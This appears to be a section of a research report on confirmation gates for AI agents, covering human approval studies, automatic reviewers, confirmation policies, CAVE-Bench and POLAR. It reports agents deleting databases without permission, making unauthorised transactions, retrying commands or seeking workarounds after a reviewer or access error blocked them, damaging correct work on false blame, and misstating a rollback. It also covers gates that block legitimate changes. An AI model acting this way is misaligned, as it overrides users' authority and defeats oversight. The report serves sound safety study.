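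A fresh observation is the most dependable way to fill a gap in what the agent knows. In the database example, a simple program that counts rows can catch the incomplete copy, but even a capable critic can't if it reads only the message "done". ACCORD's second agent probably helped for the same reason, since it could make its own lookups.

An observation helps only if it shows what the agent needs to know, though. Zhao and colleagues also ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and gave Qwen3.5-27B the actual result instead of a prediction. Its safety score was 84.7, no better than the 85.1 it got with ordinary predictions. The copy showed only the next action's result, and some violations came later in the run.

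## Do confirmation gates prevent irreversible mistakes?

Confirmation gates can prevent many irreversible mistakes, but human approval is often the weakest kind. A gate holds a proposed action until a person or another model approves it, or until the agent provides specified evidence. In a controlled study with more than a thousand testers, people approved about six in seven clearly dangerous commands. Automatic reviewers and evidence requirements have done much better in tests, although few of those tests measure how much legitimate work the gate stops.

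### What triggers a gate, and who answers

A gate's designer has to choose which actions trigger it, who or what answers, what the approver sees, and what happens after a refusal. In the database example, suppose the copy stopped at 600,000 rows and the agent is about to drop `orders` without having compared the tables:

| Who or what answers | What the approver sees | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
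| A person | the command to drop `orders` | approval, unless the person thinks to ask about the copy |
| A person | the command, and a note that the agent has not compared the tables | a request to compare them first |
| Another model | the user's messages and the agent's calls | refusal, if the model notices that no comparison came before the drop |
| A program | the record of the run | refusal until the record contains a successful comparison |

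Approval establishes permission at most, so the agent still needs to check the other preconditions. The database's owner can decide whether to delete the old table, but may know nothing about the state of the copy. A row count shows that the copy is incomplete, but the agent still has to ask the owner whether the old table is needed.

### How often people approve dangerous commands

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks users before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of the actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but they can reject a plan just because they prefer another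 approach.

A better test is to plant a command that everyone should reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one confirmation prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Anthropic also had auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, check the same commands.

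| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode | 937 of 1,053 (89.0%) |
| At least one of the two | 943 of 1,053 (89.6%) |

The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed, so having them review every command as well would have added almost nothing.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Prompt fatigue could explain this decline, but testers who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, which could account for part of it.

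Developers may be more careful with their own code than these testers were with a practice project. But a skipped check is harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command, because the command to drop `orders` looks the same whether or not the copy is complete. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that work with fewer interruptions, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Many users stop reviewing individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of how people use Claude Code. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic thinks they let the agent work and step in when something goes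 wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise edits that version control can reverse, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which the agent deleted with a single request. The pattern may also partly reflect who keeps using the product, since people who distrust agents probably stop using it sooner.

Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for confirmation, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything a shell can.

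*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the user approved an uninformative prompt; some reports fall into both groups. A prompt may, for example, ask for permission to run a setup script without showing what the script does. Reports of damage can't show how often approval prevented it, because a user who stops a harmful action has no damage to report.

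### Does the agent ask when it should?

Some gates depend on the agent to trigger them. OpenAI gives its agents instructions, called a confirmation policy, about when to pause and get the user's approval. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported that the agent asked before 91% of the relevant actions, and before at least 99.9% of purchases, high-stakes messages and changes to permissions. The three models in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) scored 0.98 to 1.00 for financial transactions and high-stakes messages, and 0.93 or 0.94 for other confirmations.

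OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures what the policy prevents. In these tests, agents worked in realistic office applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. Every task had a safe solution. The table shows how often things went wrong, in percent:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
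|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data leak | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate, mostly by preventing unauthorised transactions. But GPT-6 Astra did better without the policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it, so the choice of model can matter more than this kind of gate.

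GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for asking before financial transactions, yet made unauthorised ones at a rate of 7.4% in these harder tests. An agent that misunderstands the situation may not realise that the policy applies, and it can't ask about a danger it hasn't noticed. In a separate test of whether models avoid overwriting someone else's file changes, OpenAI scored GPT-5.6 Sol at only 0.83.

A gate in the harness doesn't depend on the agent's judgement in this way. ChatGPT agent had one called Watch Mode, which paused the agent on sensitive websites, such as banking sites, when the user became inactive or left the conversation. It could detect whether the user was present, but not whether they were paying attention.

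### Approval by another model

According to Anthropic, auto mode runs read-only tools without review, as well as edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect through version control. Nearly everything else, including shell commands, goes to a classifier, a language model that approves or blocks each call. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking. If it flags a call, it considers the call again with more reasoning.

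| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's employees, and the second from only 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few actions, the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The extra reasoning removes most false alarms but causes more misses. That is reasonable for routine commands, but an operator might prefer to use the quick filter's result for the few irreversible ones.

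In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent forcibly overwrite the project's history. The unmet precondition in these cases was permission, as in the PocketOS deletion.

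The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and makes the classifier harder for an attacker to mislead. The missing information also limits what the classifier can check. In the database example, its input showed that the agent had compared the tables, but not that they didn't match. Anthropic has since made an exception for Git commands that could discard unsaved work. The classifier now receives the current state of the project before such a command runs.

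Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study, because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task. Sessions in the two modes may also have been flagged for different reasons.

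When auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is available, the session ends.

This approach works only if the agent accepts the refusal. OpenAI tested what agents do just after Auto-review, a similar reviewer in Codex, blocks them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was an access error or another warning from the environment, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The tasks differed, but one likely reason for the gap is that Auto-review's message includes an instruction not to try anything similar, which access errors usually lack.

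### False accusations and required evidence

An agent may also damage finished work because somebody wrongly blames that work for a problem. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAVE-Bench to test this. Each of its 365 tasks starts from a correct state, which the agent either inherited from earlier work or just produced. The agent then receives a false accusation that doesn't specify a remedy. The workspace contains evidence supporting the existing work, but the facts that would refute the accusation are in an outside system the agent can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

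In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's security certificate setting for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol found that no replacement certificate existed and recognised that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. Three other models kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

Here the repair is warranted only if the alleged fault exists, which the agent cannot confirm. Across 14 models in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, with Claude Opus 5 at 19.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2%. Accusations from someone in authority did more harm than any other kind of pressure. On SafeActBench, by contrast, agents acted less often when the requester vouched for a missing record, so a person's unsupported claim can make agents either more or less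 likely to act.

Mao and colleagues then tested three interventions with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four harnesses:

- An evidence rule in the instructions tells the agent to present new, checkable evidence from the workspace before it deletes, rolls back or reverses verified work.
- An irreversible-action gate in the harness holds the same kinds of call until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms a second time.
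- A live-signal gate does the same, but only when the recent transcript suggests that the agent has accepted a false accusation or ignored evidence.

The study calls damage to correct work "over-correction" and acceptance of the blame a "false confession". These are the shares of runs with each:

| Intervention | Over-correction | False confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 39.4% |
| Evidence rule | 13.2% | 17.3% |
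| Irreversible-action gate | 11.9% | 23.1% |
| Live-signal gate | 10.8% | 18.5% |

Agents made more false confessions with the irreversible-action gate than with the evidence rule because the gate intervenes later. The rule is in the agent's instructions when the agent considers the accusation, so it can affect whether the agent accepts the blame. The gate acts only when the agent attempts a destructive call, and by then the agent may already have accepted the blame. In at least 11% of runs with the gate, the agent made a false confession but caused no damage. A false confession can still do harm, for instance by persuading the user to undo the work or stop looking for the real fault.

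The gate reduced confessions somewhat, perhaps because being asked for evidence made some agents reconsider. The difference in over-correction between the rule and the gate is too small to be a good reason for choosing one over the other. An operator could use both, but the study doesn't report results for the combination.

These results show how well the interventions prevent damage, but not how often they would block necessary repairs. Every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, so a gate that blocked every change after an accusation would score perfectly. A fair test would include true accusations, where the agent has to repair its work. Many of the damaging changes, such as the one to the certificate setting, are also easy to reverse, although the outage is not.

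### Refusing whatever lacks a way back

POLAR has the opposite weakness, because its tests include many changes that the agent should make. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a person label each state-changing tool with how its effect can be undone. Before a call runs, a program uses these labels to look for a sequence π of steps that would reverse it. An exact inverse usually scores close to 1. A compensating step scores

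w · (1 − loss),

where w is the labeller's confidence and loss reflects what compensation can't restore, such as a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.81. An irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π.

POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

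Taking the minimum prevents high scores on other steps from offsetting a low score on an irreversible one. But it ignores how many steps are doubtful. Ten steps that each score 0.81 pass the threshold, just as one does. If each step independently had a 0.81 chance of working, all ten would work only 12% of the time. The scores are a labeller's judgements, not measured probabilities, so a high score doesn't guarantee recovery.

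In tests of six models on τ²-Bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks, POLAR raised average reward in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18, but the two strongest scored lower. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. In retail, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR blocked 150 of its attempts to return delivered items, although such returns can be legitimate.

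Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. In one version for the airline tasks, the program recognised only exact inverses, and no airline tool had one, so it blocked nearly every change. Qwen3-8B gained 0.087 with this version and 0.080 with the full system.

A ban on changes can raise the reward because τ²-Bench scores the outcome of the task. If the airline's policy forbids what a customer wants, an agent that can't change anything ends with the right final state. A weak agent that often makes wrong changes benefits more from a ban than a strong one does.

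Reward does not measure the harm that a gate prevents. If POLAR stops a disastrous call in a task that the agent then fails anyway, the reward is zero with or without the gate. If POLAR blocks a legitimate return, the reward falls even though the block prevented no harm. A wrong seat and a lost payment can also reduce the reward by the same amount. To measure the harm prevented, someone would have to judge what each blocked call would have done, and Kang and colleagues have no such judgments for the 1,745 calls that POLAR blocked.

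POLAR's score also measures only whether someone could undo an action, not whether the user authorised it. A customer who wants to return a camera may be happy for the return to be final. Asking the customer would resolve many of these cases. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks for consent, but they have no verified results for it.

### Do frequent prompts train people to click yes?

People may learn to approve requests without reading them if a gate prompts them too often. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is consistent with this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on earlier research about security warnings to argue that a prompt doesn't ensure that users understand the request.

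Asking for confirmation less often should help, but on these figures it would not be enough, because the testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Reducing the number of prompts is also difficult. When Waghmare and Sufi sorted tools by their Reversibility Classes, agents had to request confirmation about as often as under a rule that stopped every write.

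Permission rules that users set in advance also reduce prompts. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a survey by Michael and Roesner that found such permissions may not fit a later situation. In an extreme case, an agent deleted a database using Crane's token for managing web domains.

An automatic reviewer can take over most routine approvals, but Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This advice is compatible with its poor results for human reviewers if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously, but the study didn't test that.

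Prompts could also state which precondition is unverified, as in "Drop `orders`? The agent has not compared it with the copy." A user who sees only "Run this command?" has to work out what might go wrong. Cuadron and colleagues' SABER also explains a call in plain words before asking for confirmation, but a language model played the user in its evaluation. None of the studies above compared the two kinds of prompt with real people, so the benefit of the more specific prompt is plausible but untested.

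The harness should write this warning from its own record of the run. An agent may not know that it skipped a check, and it can be wrong about its own actions, as the Replit agent was about the rollback. If a program can do the check, the harness can run it without asking the user. People can then focus on questions that only they can answer, such as whether anyone still needs the old table.

Delay is an alternative to refusal. Railway's 48-hour hold on deleted volumes lets the agent finish its task and gives the customer time to object. A false alarm then means some waiting and extra storage, whereas a refusal can make a legitimate task fail. Delay also requires no approval, so users don't get into the habit of clicking yes.

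A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose the time until someone notices is random, with an exponential distribution and an average of m. A delay of length D then catches a share

1 − e^(−D/m)

of the mistakes. A 48-hour delay catches nearly all of them if people notice after six hours on average, but only about 13% if they take two weeks. Some actions can't wait at all. A customer who reports a stolen card needs the bank to block it immediately, even though a wrongly blocked card could leave someone unable to pay for a hotel that night.
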